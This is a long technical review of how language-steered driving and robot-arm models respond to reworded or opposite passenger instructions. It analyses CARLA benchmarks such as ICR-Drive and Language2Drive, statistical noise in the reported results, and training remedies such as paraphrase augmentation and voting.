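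*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) concludes that researchers can study the effect of a CARLA setting only statistically, over multiple runs. The same applies to an instruction's wording.

To find out whether a wording is worse in general, researchers need to test it with many seeds and average the results, even if the simulator is perfectly repeatable. A paraphrase that shifts the car by ten centimeters might cause a collision on one drive, but the same shift might prevent a collision in different traffic.

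### The missing repeats

Hamid and colleagues don't report repeated runs with the original wording, error bars or the number of routes. They also don't show how much results varied across the eight versions of each rewording, so readers can't tell whether all the paraphrases did somewhat worse or one or two did very badly.

Shao and colleagues report that the best version of LMDrive scored 66.5 ± 3.6 on the Tiny track and 36.2 ± 2.3 on the full track over three runs, which gives some idea of how much scores normally vary. If these ranges are standard deviations, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 5.1 points on the Tiny track and 3.3 on the full track. LMDrive's 14.9-point drop with paraphrases on the Tiny track is almost three standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be chance alone. Its 5.1-point rise on the full track is only about one and a half standard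 deviations and could well be chance.

The two noise results on the full track are 14.5 points apart, which is hard to explain by simulator variation alone. The difference in how noise was added probably contributed, since the templates also shortened the instructions. But estimates from three runs are rough, and another version of LMDrive had a standard deviation of 3.8 points on the full track. If both noise results varied that much, the gap would be less than three standard deviations of the difference between them.

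These calculations assume that the score with the original wording came from one ordinary run. If that run was unusually good, every reworded version would look worse by comparison. The similar results from template and GPT-4o paraphrases don't rule this out, because Hamid and colleagues compared both with the same original score.

ICR-Drive reports a score of 70.40 with the original instructions, which is higher than both averages Shao and colleagues published for LMDrive on the Tiny track, 55.5 with Vicuna and 66.5 with LLaVA-v1.5. Hamid and colleagues mention Vicuna-7B as an example of LMDrive's language model but don't specify which version they ran. If they used Vicuna, their score with paraphrases (55.46) almost exactly matches the published score with the original wording, and the high baseline needs more explanation than the drop. If they used LLaVA-v1.5, their baseline is only about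 four points above the published average, and most of the drop remains even when measured from that average.

Hamid and colleagues may have copied BEVDriver's scores for the original instructions from Winter and colleagues instead of running the model again. Its Driving Score and Route Completion are 70.2 and 81.3 on the Tiny track and 48.9 and 59.7 on the full track, and all four match the three-run averages that Winter and colleagues published. Hamid and colleagues describe running each model with the original instructions first, but new runs in a simulator that varies this much would be unlikely to reproduce all four numbers. If they did copy the scores, the comparison mixes the effect of the wording with differences in hardware and settings, which fixed seeds wouldn't remove.

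Such differences can be large. When Winter and colleagues retrained a version of LMDrive and tested it with their own frame rate and controller settings, it scored 14.2 on the full track, compared with the published 31.3. (The retraining may account for part of this gap.)

The most useful addition would be to run the original wording of each route ten times instead of once, which would show how much the score varies when the wording doesn't change. This would add only nine drives per route, while ICR-Drive's templates already require 32 reworded drives per route in addition to the original.

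### Fewer infractions on a shorter drive

With template paraphrases, BEVDriver's Infraction Score on the full track rose from 0.820 to 0.957, while its Route Completion fell from 59.7% to 45.2%. The higher Infraction Score does not necessarily mean safer driving, because a car that stops or leaves the route early has less time to hit anything or run a red light.

A car can get a higher Driving Score by stopping early than by finishing the route. Suppose each red light a car runs multiplies its Infraction Score by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but runs two red lights scores 100 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 49, while a car that stops halfway without an infraction scores 50. The CARLA leaderboard's organizers later changed the penalty formula because participants could raise their scores by finding the best moment to stop. ICR-Drive uses the older, multiplicative score.

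The shorter drives don't fully explain BEVDriver's improvement. At the original rate of infractions per meter, covering 45.2% of the route instead of 59.7% would have raised the Infraction Score to only about 0.86. Perhaps the drives ended before the hardest junctions, or the car moved more cautiously. The difference could also come from the baseline, if the team did copy it from a different setup.

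Hamid and colleagues recommend Route Completion and the worst drop in Driving Score as the main measures of robustness to wording. Route Completion is more informative here, but it doesn't distinguish a car that takes a wrong turn from one that stops safely, so the team also recorded how drives ended. Drives with vague instructions mostly ended because the car left the route, while with noisy instructions the car more often ran out of time or got stuck.

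### When an instruction is too vague

When GPT-4o reworded the instructions vaguely, LMDrive's Driving Score on the Tiny track fell from 70.40 to 36.63, the largest drop from any rewording meant to preserve the goal. Hamid and colleagues call this a "silent failure" because the car makes a plausible but wrong maneuver with no sign of uncertainty.

Taking the wrong turn is a failure only where the scene shows which turn to take. At a crossroads, even a perfect driver who had to guess after "Make a turn up ahead" would leave the planned route about half the time. ICR-Drive doesn't separate the two situations, so its scores don't measure how often the models missed information available in the scene.

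A human driver at the crossroads would ask whether to turn left or right, but neither model has an output for asking questions while driving. Both can signal that an instruction is finished, and Shao and colleagues used this signal to teach LMDrive to discard impossible instructions, such as a lane change on a single-lane road. A vague instruction is still possible to follow, though, and discarding it doesn't tell the passenger that it was incomplete.

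The scoring wouldn't reward a car for asking a question either. A car that waited for an answer would lose Route Completion if its time ran out, while one that guessed would complete the route about half the time. A fairer test would label each junction by the number of turns that fit the instruction. If only one fits, the car should take it without asking. If several fit, the test should give the car credit for asking and supply an answer.

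The timing of the question also matters. At 30 kilometers per hour, a car 50 meters from a junction reaches it in six seconds, which is enough for a short exchange if the system detects the problem right away. If nobody answers, stopping in the junction could be more dangerous than choosing either road. The car could continue along its current road, or pull over safely and ask again. In LangAuto, a wrong turn can end the drive and forfeit the rest of the score, but for a passenger it often means only a short detour.

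## Reworded passenger requests and their opposites

ICR-Drive compares a car's score before and after a rewording. A car that ignores its passenger would do well, because it drives the same way whatever the passenger says. Language2Drive (You et al.) therefore also changes what the passenger wants. A system that follows language should behave the same after a paraphrase and differently after a request for something else.

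### One scene, two requests

The main experiment uses 64 pairs of requests in CARLA. The car could carry out either request in a pair from the same starting scene, but not both in one drive. At one junction, the passenger wants to turn left in one drive and go straight in the other. On another road, the car must either pass a slow truck or stay behind it. The map, the vehicles' starting positions and the random seed are the same for both requests.

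Each request has three wordings, so each pair of opposite requests takes six drives, and each system makes 384 drives in all. The pairs are divided equally among four kinds of task: single maneuvers, behavior the car must keep up along a stretch of road, travel to named places, and programs with several steps, such as "First visit B208, then go to F206."

To succeed, the car must do everything in the request before a deadline, without satisfying the opposite request, colliding with anything, leaving the road or running a red light.

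### Individual and paired success

For one wording of a pair, let *s*₀ and *s*₁ be 1 if the car completed the first and second request, and 0 if it did not. Then:

individual success = 100 × average of (*s*₀ + *s*₁)/2

paired success = 100 × average of *s*₀ × *s*₁

The averages cover all pairs and wordings. A hypothetical car that always turns left would complete every request to turn left and none to go straight, so its individual success would be 50 and its paired success 0. The table compares these scores with an actual result from SimLingo, a research VLA trained in CARLA.

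| Car | "Left" in wordings 1, 2, 3 | "Straight" in wordings 1, 2, 3 | Individual | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left | yes, yes, yes | no, no, no | 50 | 0 |
| SimLingo at one junction | yes, no, no | yes, yes, yes | 66.7 | 33.3 |

The imaginary car is perfectly consistent only because its behavior doesn't depend on the wording. SimLingo is less consistent, but it completed both requests in the first wording.

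A few completed pairs don't prove that a system follows its passenger's requests, because a system that ignores language can still complete a pair by luck. If it chooses left or straight at random in each drive, it matches both requests a quarter of the time, which You et al. derive as the maximum for such a system. Starting both drives with the same seed should lead to the same random choice in each, but doesn't guarantee it.

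### Results in the simulator

Two of the six main systems, LMDrive and SimLingo, learned to drive in the CARLA simulator. The other four, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, learned mainly from recordings of real driving. The last three columns count requests, out of a total of 128.

| System | Individual success | Paired success | Requests completed at least once | In all three wordings | In only some wordings |
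|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 12.24% | 0% | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.07% | 1.04% | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| SimLingo | 7.81% | 1.04% | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Qwen-Drive | 1.82% | 0% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| OneVL | 0.52% | 0% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0.26% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Together, the six systems succeeded in 118 drives. In 110 of these (93.2%), the same system failed the opposite request in the matching wording. The highest paired success rate was 1.04%, or two successes in 192 attempts. No system completed both requests of a pair in all three wordings.

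SimLingo's two successes were at junctions. Alpamayo 1.5 succeeded once with a pair about lanes and once with a pair about passing or following a slow vehicle. No system completed a pair involving a named place or a program with several steps. No system completed a request in any of the 504 drives with ordered visits, conditional parking or a remembered destination.

### How often the wording mattered

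SimLingo's outcome changed with the wording for only 9 of its 128 requests, or 7%. The rate is low mainly because 113 of the requests failed in all three wordings and therefore counted as unchanged, so it is weak evidence that the model is robust to rewording.

It is more useful to count only the requests that a system completed at least once. Among these, success depended on the wording for 9 of 15 requests (60%) with SimLingo, 12 of 16 (75%) with Alpamayo 1.5, and 3 of 17 (18%) with LMDrive.

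LMDrive was therefore the most consistent of the three, but it never completed both requests in a pair. It may have completed those 17 requests because it would have driven that way regardless, or it may follow requests but have the skill to carry out only a few of them. If its 17 completed requests were scattered at random over the 64 pairs, there would be about a 29% chance that no two fell in the same pair, so its score of zero doesn't rule out either explanation.

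A change in outcome also doesn't mean the car misunderstood a wording. At the junction in the earlier table, You and colleagues first requested the left turn with "Turn left at this intersection." Their second wording used "junction" instead of "intersection", and their third used "go left" instead of "turn left". SimLingo met a looser criterion for the left turn in all three drives, but it failed the second and third because of safety violations.

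You and colleagues report results under looser criteria for every task. Based on their counts, SimLingo met these criteria at least once for 65 to 67 requests, and its outcome changed with the wording for seven of them, or about 11%. The same calculation gives about 14% for Alpamayo 1.5 and 13% for LMDrive, so the large difference between the three systems nearly disappears under these criteria. For SimLingo and Alpamayo 1.5, rewording seems to have affected whether they completed a maneuver cleanly more than which maneuver they attempted. However, the looser criteria can be very lenient. For some parking requests, the car only has to pass through an enlarged area at roughly the right angle and doesn't have to stop.

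### One drive per wording

Each system drove each wording once, with one seed, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between drives. Suppose a car has a 73% chance of completing each request, whatever the wording. Over three drives, it would fail at least once on 60% of the requests it completed at least once, which matches SimLingo's figure. A 62% chance would give 75%, which matches Alpamayo 1.5's.

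Variation of this size is plausible in CARLA, given the differences Osikowicz et al. saw between identical runs. You et al. acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of wording from this variation with only one seed. In a supplementary experiment, they repeated some drives with unchanged requests, but only for SimLingo and only for three pairs in a different simulator. Repeating every CARLA request three times in its original wording would show how much the results vary when the wording stays the same.

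Three wordings also cover little of what passengers might say. The requests follow templates and average about seven words. *Instructions Before Actions* (Martinez-Sanchez and Greer, 2026) compares a passenger's directions with Google Maps announcements for the same 87 maneuvers. The passenger used words such as "here" or "now" for 44% of the maneuvers and almost never named a road, while Google Maps named the road for 93%. The study recorded only one passenger, but phrases like "right here" are a harder test than replacing "intersection" with "junction".

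### Low success as an explanation

The 93.2% figure is less informative than it looks, because systems that rarely succeed will rarely succeed on both requests in a pair. If each system had the same number of successful drives but success on one request were unrelated to success on its opposite, about 91% of the successes would still be paired with a failure. The CARLA results alone therefore can't show whether the systems ignored the requests or drove too poorly to complete them.

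You et al. provide better evidence in a test where models only predict a path from recorded driving. The test uses 241 pairs of opposite requests, such as stopping and continuing, on recordings from Waymo, the robotaxi company. The model Fast-dDrive fulfilled 34.85% of individual requests. If success on one request were unrelated to success on its opposite, it should have fulfilled both in about 29 pairs, but it never did. Two versions of Qwen-Drive had similar scores and also completed no pairs. DriveMA-2B fulfilled 38.38% of individual requests but completed only three pairs, compared with about 35 expected. One would expect this pattern from models that choose a speed based on the scene and keep it whatever the request.

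In a larger set of 441 pairs, the reference paths for the two requests were 3.96 meters apart on average, but each model's two predicted paths were only 0.18 to 0.36 meters apart.

You and colleagues also tested eight systems in a simulator built from real recordings, using 30 pairs of requests, with one wording per request. Only SimLingo completed a pair, by keeping to 3–7 km/h in one drive and 8–12 km/h in the other. Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions and never left the road, but its two drives in a pair were typically only 0.15 meters apart. But some requests were unrealistically precise. One pair contrasted 19.25–20.75 km/h with 21.25–22.75 km/h, a distinction that few passengers would make and that tests speed control more than understanding.

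It is also uncertain whether every CARLA request was achievable. According to the paper's main text, a driver program with access to the answers completed both requests in every pair, but the appendix describes live checks of only 47 cases in CARLA.

### Adapters and navigation commands

None of these models was built for Language2Drive, so each needs a software adapter that supplies its inputs and uses its output to drive. The adapters use different cameras and controllers, and some convert the passenger's sentence into a command or nearby target the model expects. Qwen-Drive, OneVL and Impromptu-VLA planned only once per simulated second and together account for 10 of the 118 successful drives. Their scores may reflect unfamiliar images or poor control as well as weak use of language.

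Some models also take a navigation command, such as a code for "left", as a separate input. In a path-prediction test on another set of recordings, You et al. kept this input at neutral or straight for Qwen-Drive, whatever the sentence requested.

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer's results suggest this could matter a great deal. They recorded 321 approaches to real junctions and asked the model for every legal maneuver the driver had not made, using the same camera images and recent motion. The table shows how often the predicted path matched the request. The figures in brackets are the gain, in percentage points, over the model's prediction with no instruction.

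| Model | 15 meters before the stop line | 5 meters before |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Drive, sentence only | 43% (+19) | 34% (+21) |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence and command | 78% (+54) | 89% (+77) |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 32% (+8) | 10% (+2) |
| Alpamayo 2 Super, after further training | 55% (+31) | 25% (+18) |

Qwen-Drive responded to the sentence, but it responded much more strongly to a command making the same request. A passenger who can only speak would depend on the sentence, the weaker input, unless other software translates speech into commands. Further training on drives recorded with spoken directions from a navigation app made Alpamayo 2 Super more responsive to the sentence, but the model still failed three-quarters of the requests at 5 meters.

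Yang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *NudgeVAD*, found a similar relationship between sentences and commands. Adding a sentence barely helped their planner when the commands were reliable, but it reduced the average error of the predicted path from 3.166 to 2.806 meters when the commands were random. A sentence adds little when another input already supplies the route, so a test can detect a model's use of language only if no other input reveals the answer.

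### What path errors can hide

Many studies measure the distance between a predicted path and the one the human driver took. This is a poor measure of whether a model follows requests, because most moments in a drive come before the turn, when the right path is the same for every request. In Martinez-Sanchez and Greer's test on passenger drives, the instruction changed the average error of the further-trained Alpamayo 2 Super by less than a centimeter, although the same model gained 31 points in the junction test.

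*doPlan* (Roy, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with the correct passenger instruction, an unrelated instruction from another drive, an instruction changed to request something different, or no instruction. Alpamayo 2.0 had an average error of 1.451 meters with no instruction, 1.834 with the correct one and 1.816 with the unrelated one. Both instructions increased its error, and the correct one was no more helpful than the unrelated one. Only OpenEMMA did better with the correct instruction than with none, by 3.5 centimeters.

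These results don't show that the models would miss a turn. Only 9.8% of the instructions that Roy and colleagues could match to a later maneuver were followed by that maneuver within the five seconds that the models predicted. For most of the others, a perfect model would have had no reason to change its path yet. But a perfect model wouldn't have become less accurate either, and three of the four models did.

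In an earlier paper on OpenEMMA, *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning* (2026), Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer conclude that passengers' instructions can directly shape a planned path. Both findings can be true, since an instruction can change a path without changing it in the requested direction.

### Evidence that language does steer

Some tests give much better results. In *Cartender*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also swapped feasible requests in the same scene. SimLingo's predicted paths fulfilled both requests in 50% of pairs, and removing the instruction moved its path by an average of 2.5 meters. It fulfilled 72.8% of individual requests. If that figure covers the same scenes and the failures were unrelated, SimLingo should have fulfilled both requests in about 53% of pairs, which is close to the observed 50%. Its failures therefore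 don't look like those of a model with one fixed preference.

The same experiment gives 21.13% for Qwen-Drive and 3.20% for LMDrive. Qwen-Drive's result also comes from Waymo recordings, on which You and colleagues found no completed pairs. Two researchers worked on both papers, so a disagreement between rival teams is unlikely to explain the difference. The papers used different requests, criteria and ways of giving Qwen-Drive the instruction, and these choices evidently affect the score greatly.

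*Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher scores on Action Dreaming, a set of alternative instructions for CARLA scenes. The baseline model succeeded on 70.11% of the instructions, and the improved model succeeded on 87.16%, including 97.42% of lane changes. The paper doesn't score matched pairs or paraphrases. But if the instructions formed balanced pairs of opposites, a model that ignored them could score at most 50%, and a model that scored 87.16% would have followed both requests in at least 74% of pairs.

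Action Dreaming is easier than Language2Drive because the model predicts a short path instead of completing a drive, and because the instructions cover tasks such as changing speed, changing lanes and stopping, which resemble the training data of SimLingo and similar models. SimLingo's scores of 50% on Action Dreaming and 1.04% on Language2Drive are therefore consistent. The model can often choose the requested maneuver when the task is familiar, but it rarely completes a long or unfamiliar request without a mistake.

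In *Latent-Centroid Steering*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer indirect evidence that models of this type give too little weight to instructions. They strengthened the effect of navigation commands in a model based on SimLingo, and its success rate on the CARLA benchmark Bench2Drive rose from 65.78% to 71.16%. The 65.78% figure has a reported spread of 3.9 points, so part of the gain may be due to chance.

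VLAs that control robot arms show a similar weakness. According to *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), they often repeat a well-learned action when given a different feasible instruction in the same scene.

### Text the model writes itself

Some driving models write a short comment about the scene before they act. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether these comments help SimLingo by running it with and without them on Bench2Drive. The study repeated each route and applied statistical tests, which Language2Drive lacks. The comments improved driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6%, and had no clear effect on the rest.

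This is only indirect evidence about passengers' requests, because the model wrote the text itself. But it suggests that text can affect SimLingo's driving strongly in some situations and hardly at all in most, so an average over many routes could hide the difference.

A model's comments also don't reliably show whether it followed a request. You et al. describe a drive in which the passenger asked Alpamayo 1.5 to stay behind a slow truck. The model passed the truck and described doing so. In another drive, it described a lane change while the car stayed in its lane, as the passenger had requested.

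## Why wording changes answers and what reduces the effect

Rewording a question could change a model's answer because the model scores two answers almost equally, guesses from the words alone, was trained on too few phrasings, or links words only weakly to parts of the image. Experiments with simulated robot arms confirm that training on too few phrasings can cause the problem, but the evidence for the other causes is indirect.

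### Which rewordings change the most answers

*PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 general-purpose VLMs from seven families on multiple-choice questions, mostly about everyday images. A language model reworded the questions. The team rescaled the scores so that 0 matches random guessing and 1 is perfect. For a question with two options, a consistency of 0.63 on this scale means the model gave the same answer 81.5% of the time. The table shows averages over all models.

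| Rewording of "Which animal has longer fur?" | Accuracy | Consistency with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | – |
| "State which animal has longer fur." | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| "Which fur is longer?" | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| "In the presented picture, which animal has longer fur?" | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| "Which animal has not longer fur?" | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| "Which animal has less long fur?" | 0.36 | 0.24 |
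| "Which animal has shorter fur?" | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The last three rewordings reverse the correct answer, so for them consistency measures how often a model changed its answer as it should. Models changed their answers least reliably when the question used an opposite such as "shorter", even though that question is better English than the one with "not".

Among the rewordings that keep the meaning, longer questions worsened the answers most. Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* when they added unnecessary details, such as an object's color or position, to questions about everyday photographs. They checked that people still gave equivalent answers. On yes-or-no and number questions, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 13%.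 The researchers say they do not yet know why.

The InternVL2 family was the most consistent in Schmalfuss and colleagues' tests. Its average consistency rose with model size, from 0.31 at 1 billion parameters to 0.71 at 40 billion, though these averages also cover changes to the image, such as blurring. The team suggests that carefully selected training data may help, because families trained on such data did better than some trained on over a billion examples, mostly collected from the web with little cleaning. This is a conjecture, because the families also differ in other ways.

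The ranking may also be out of date. Qwen-VL was among the least consistent models in the older test, but its successor Qwen2.5-VL-7B was only 0.3 points less consistent than InternVL3-8B on weather questions in the driving benchmark by Gangisetty and colleagues.

### Answers near a tie

If near-ties caused most flips, models would flip mainly on questions where they had little confidence in any answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B ten paraphrases of each question about a set of everyday photographs. The model gave the same answer to every wording for 67% of the questions. The correlation between this stability and the model's confidence was only 0.28, compared with 0.76 for stability under small changes to the image, such as a shift of a few pixels. The model's confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether a paraphrase would flip its answer.

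Near-ties between possible answers still help explain why wording changes the model's answer. Questions that are unstable when the image changes also tend to be unstable when the text changes, and confidence accounts for about three-quarters of the information the two kinds of instability share.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also plotted the probability of one model's answer as they shifted a photograph sideways. The probability swung widely instead of hovering around 0.5. This is direct evidence that a flip can involve a large change in probability, although they changed the image rather than the wording of the question.

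### Guessing from the words alone

A model can sometimes guess an answer from the question without using the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* tested 12 models on DriveBench, a set of questions about road scenes, and repeated the test with every image replaced by a black one. GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score on open-ended questions about what would happen next and what the car should do. Another language model graded these answers and gave credit for plausible explanations, and advice to slow down and keep a safe distance would sound plausible for most roads.

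Multiple-choice questions are harder to pass with general advice, but some models did as well on them without images. On questions about how an object was moving, with three options each, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with the images and 59.5% without them. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 50.0% both times. Other models clearly used the images. Qwen2-VL-72B, for example, dropped from 60.0% to 23.5% without them. The questions named a camera and gave the object's coordinates, which helps a model guess how the object is moving.

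The black-image test did not include paraphrases, so its connection to wording is an inference. A model that relies only on the words can't use the image to correct its answer when the words change. But a strong bias toward one answer can also make a model more consistent. In the original driving questions used to build DriveBench, "Going Straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own behavior. A model that learned to give that answer every time would not change it when those questions were reworded.

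One experiment in the study did change the words while keeping the image, by mentioning in the question that the image was damaged, for example by artificial snow. GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage, by between 3.8 and 14.3 points. LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy never changed by more than 2.6 points, but the researchers found that LLaVA-1.5 kept answering "Going ahead" whatever the image showed, so its stability did not make it the better model. Other models may have lost some accuracy for a good reason, because they sometimes replied that the image was too poor to tell.

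Training can teach a model to rely on the wording of the answer options instead of the video. For *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Kulgod, Ye and colleagues at the robotaxi company Zoox used Gemini 2.5 to write four-option questions about the maneuvers of other road users in ten-second overhead clips. After they trained Qwen2-VL-2B on these questions, it scored 91.9% with the video blanked out, 66.9 points above chance, on questions that did not offer "agent not visible" as an option. Gemini had written both the right and the wrong options, and the trained model had learned to tell them apart by their language.

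The team then replaced the wrong options with correct answers taken from other clips, so that every option came from the same source. After training on the new questions, the model scored 27.9% without video, 2.9 points above chance. When "agent not visible" was a wrong option, the model without video chose the correct maneuver only 0.2% of the time, down from 64.7%. This drop is an improvement because, without video, the model has no evidence of which maneuver occurred.

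The change lowered accuracy with video from 93.8% to 75.7%, though it recovered to 88.1% when the team also trained the parts of the model that process images. A model that picks the right option by its style would probably change its answer if someone rewrote the options, but Kulgod and colleagues did not test any paraphrases.

### Too few phrasings in training

In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that controls a simulated robot arm. Its developers had tuned it on sets of ten tasks, with one fixed instruction per task. On one set, the model succeeded in 85.6% of runs with the training instructions and 47.6% with paraphrases. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the success rate by 14.8 percentage points, while restructuring the sentence lowered it by 48.0.

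At the first step of a later training run, the model's average loss corresponded to a probability of over 99.9% for each correct piece of an action with the training instruction, but only about 7% with a paraphrase, so the changes in its answers did not come from near-ties.

To test the cause, the team trained two copies of the model further on the same recorded movements, one with 210 paraphrases of the ten instructions and the other with only the original instructions. The copy trained with only the originals still scored 32.0 points lower with paraphrases than with the originals. The copy trained with paraphrases scored 2.0 points higher with them, a difference within the margin of error. The copies differed only in the wording they had seen, so narrow wording in training must have caused most of the original loss.

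Faulty paraphrases don't explain the loss either. One of the researchers judged that 32% of the paraphrases used in the tests changed the task, but the loss on the rest was still 35.7 points.

A similar effect is plausible in driving, where question sets such as NuScenes-QA rely on a few dozen templates. But training on varied wording does not guarantee that a model will handle new wording. LMDrive was trained on eight phrasings of each instruction, and its score on short routes still fell when Hamid and colleagues paraphrased the instructions.

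### Weak links between words and image regions

To answer a question about "the cyclist ahead of the bus", a model has to connect those words to the right part of the image. If the connection is weak, rewording the phrase as "the bike in front of the bus" might lead it to a different object.

Some results fit this explanation. In one of Schmalfuss and colleagues' tests, models saw two photographs side by side and had to choose the one that fit the question. The team then replaced the correct photograph so that the other became correct. On average, the models changed their answers only about as often as they would have by guessing. On DriveBench, GPT-4o sometimes had trouble with objects that the question identified by coordinates. In the driving benchmark by Gangisetty and colleagues, all the models were more consistent on questions about weather than on questions about junctions, which often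 depend on where things are.

Each of these results has other possible explanations, including bad paraphrases in the junction questions. None of the studies recorded which part of the image a model used for each wording, so the explanation is still a conjecture. A study could test it by having the model mark the object it is describing and checking whether its answer flips when the mark moves.

### Training on more phrasings

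In driving, changes to training have so far had small effects on a related problem, the accuracy that models lose when the answer options are shuffled. FutureVQA's tuning on descriptions of future scenes reduced this loss by about two points. Kulgod and colleagues removed the options from some training questions so that the model had to write its own answer. This cut the loss from 9.3 to 6.5 points when they left the image-processing parts unchanged, but when they trained the whole model, the loss was slightly larger with this method (4.5 points) than without it (3.7).

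Training on paraphrases worked much better for robot arms. After Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA on paraphrases, its success rate on paraphrased instructions rose from 47.6% to 83.6%. Its success rate also rose on two kinds of instructions it had not seen in training, from 57.6% to 83.6% on more conversational wordings and from 56.8% to 74.8% on misspelled instructions.

Training with this method took about an hour, and using a language model to write and check paraphrases for all 40 tasks in the benchmark cost $7.25. Success with the original instructions fell from 85.6% to 81.6% after training. It also fell to 82.8% in the copy trained without paraphrases, and both drops were within the margin of error.

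A model could also become consistent by ignoring its instructions. To check for this, the team gave the trained model an instruction for a different task in the same scene. The model completed the scene's original task in only 2.8% of runs, so it was still using the instruction.

The main risk is training on bad paraphrases. If a developer pairs "Make a turn up ahead" only with recordings of left turns, the model may learn that "turn" means "turn left". Li and colleagues could not rule out that their trained model had become less sensitive to some real differences between tasks.

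### Penalizing disagreement

Another approach adds a penalty during training when two wordings *Q* and *Q′* lead to different probabilities. For a correct answer *a*, the quantity that training tries to reduce is:

loss = −½ [log P(*a* | *Q*) + log P(*a* | *Q′*)] + λ*D*

*D* = Σ [P(*k* | *Q*) − P(*k* | *Q′*)] × [log P(*k* | *Q*) − log P(*k* | *Q′*)], with the sum over all answers *k*

The first part rewards correct answers. *D* is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

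*D* doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a model can eliminate it by always giving the same answer. Suppose a model answers the headlights question for equal numbers of dark and bright scenes. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 with one wording and 0.6 with the other, so it is right every time. With natural logarithms, the first part of its loss is 0.31 and *D* is 0.54, for a total of 0.85 when λ = 1. A model that ignores the image and always gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 and no penalty, so training would favor it over the accurate model.

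Unbalanced data makes this worse. If "yes" is correct in 80% of the scenes, a model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.50, which is lower than the useful model's loss whenever λ is above about 0.36. A model that is confident and correct with each wording would have a lower loss than either. The constant answer is therefore not the best solution, but it may be the easiest one for a model that has trouble interpreting the images.

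Li and colleagues tried this kind of penalty on OpenVLA with λ = 1. The model did not start ignoring its instructions, but the penalty did not measurably improve on training with paraphrases alone. The success rate on paraphrased instructions was 81.6% with the penalty and 83.6% without it, a difference within the margin of error. Training on paraphrases had already brought the probabilities closer together. The penalty also required the model to process each training example twice, once for each wording.

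### Voting over several wordings

A system can reword a request several ways, run the model on each version, and choose the most common answer. Movements rarely match exactly, so Li and colleagues instead chose the action closest to all the others. Averaging the movements would be dangerous, because the average of a path to the left of an obstacle and a path to its right leads into the obstacle.

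The table gives OpenVLA's success rates on the same set of tasks.

| Instructions given to the model | Success |
|---|---|
| Training instruction | 85.6% |
| Training instruction and three paraphrases, with a vote | 68.8% |
| One paraphrase | 47.6% |
| Three paraphrases, with a vote | 53.2% |
| Three paraphrases, using the action with the highest confidence | 57.6% |
| One paraphrase, sampled four times, with a vote | 58.0% |
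| One paraphrase, after training on paraphrases | 83.6% |

Adding paraphrases to the training instruction lowered the score by 16.8 points. Passengers will rarely use the exact training instruction, so comparing one paraphrase with a vote among three is more relevant to them. The vote scored 5.6 points higher than the single paraphrase, but this difference could be due to chance.

A simple formula for averages shows why voting helps so little. If each of *K* answers has a bias that depends on its wording, plus independent random error with variance σ², then:

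expected squared error = (average bias)² + σ²/*K*

Combining more answers reduces random error, but bias remains unless the biases of different wordings cancel out. The paraphrases given to OpenVLA mostly shared a bias because the model had not been trained on any of them.

Voting also takes time. For a related robot model, voting across four wordings increased the time per decision from 101 to 301 milliseconds. A car moving at 30 kilometers per hour travels 1.7 meters in the extra 200 milliseconds. This delay matters little for a request to park in a certain space, but more for an instruction given just before a turn.

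### Rewriting requests into a standard form

Software can also convert each request into wording the model was trained on. Li and colleagues matched each paraphrase to the most similar training instruction by comparing three-letter sequences, which found the right instruction for 95.5% of 1,398 paraphrases. On the set of tasks in the table, whose instructions differ only in where an object is, the method was right for only 85.7% of ordinary paraphrases and 75.7% of restructured sentences.

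The team did not run the robot with the matched instructions, but their other results allow a rough estimate of how often it would succeed. OpenVLA succeeded in 85.6% of runs with the right instruction and 2.4% with the wrong one, so matching should give about 0.857 × 85.6% + 0.143 × 2.4% = 74% for ordinary paraphrases. That is much better than 47.6% without matching, but worse than 83.6% after training on paraphrases. The errors would also be more serious, because a wrong match sends the robot to do a different task.

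In driving, navigation commands already provide a standard form. In the junction tests by Martinez-Sanchez and Greer, Qwen-Drive followed a request much more often when it came with a matching command. Converting speech into commands would therefore help with ordinary turns. But a request such as "Stop behind the white van" may have no matching command. Software that always picks the nearest command could also turn "Make a turn up ahead" into "left" without reporting that the request gave no direction.

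### Treating disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between wordings can also signal that an answer may be wrong. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' test on everyday photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 85% of the time on questions it answered consistently across paraphrases, compared with 78.7% overall. These figures imply that it was right about 66% of the time on the third of questions it answered inconsistently. Flagging those questions would catch about half of the model's errors, but about two in three flagged answers would be correct. This check would also require ten extra queries per question.

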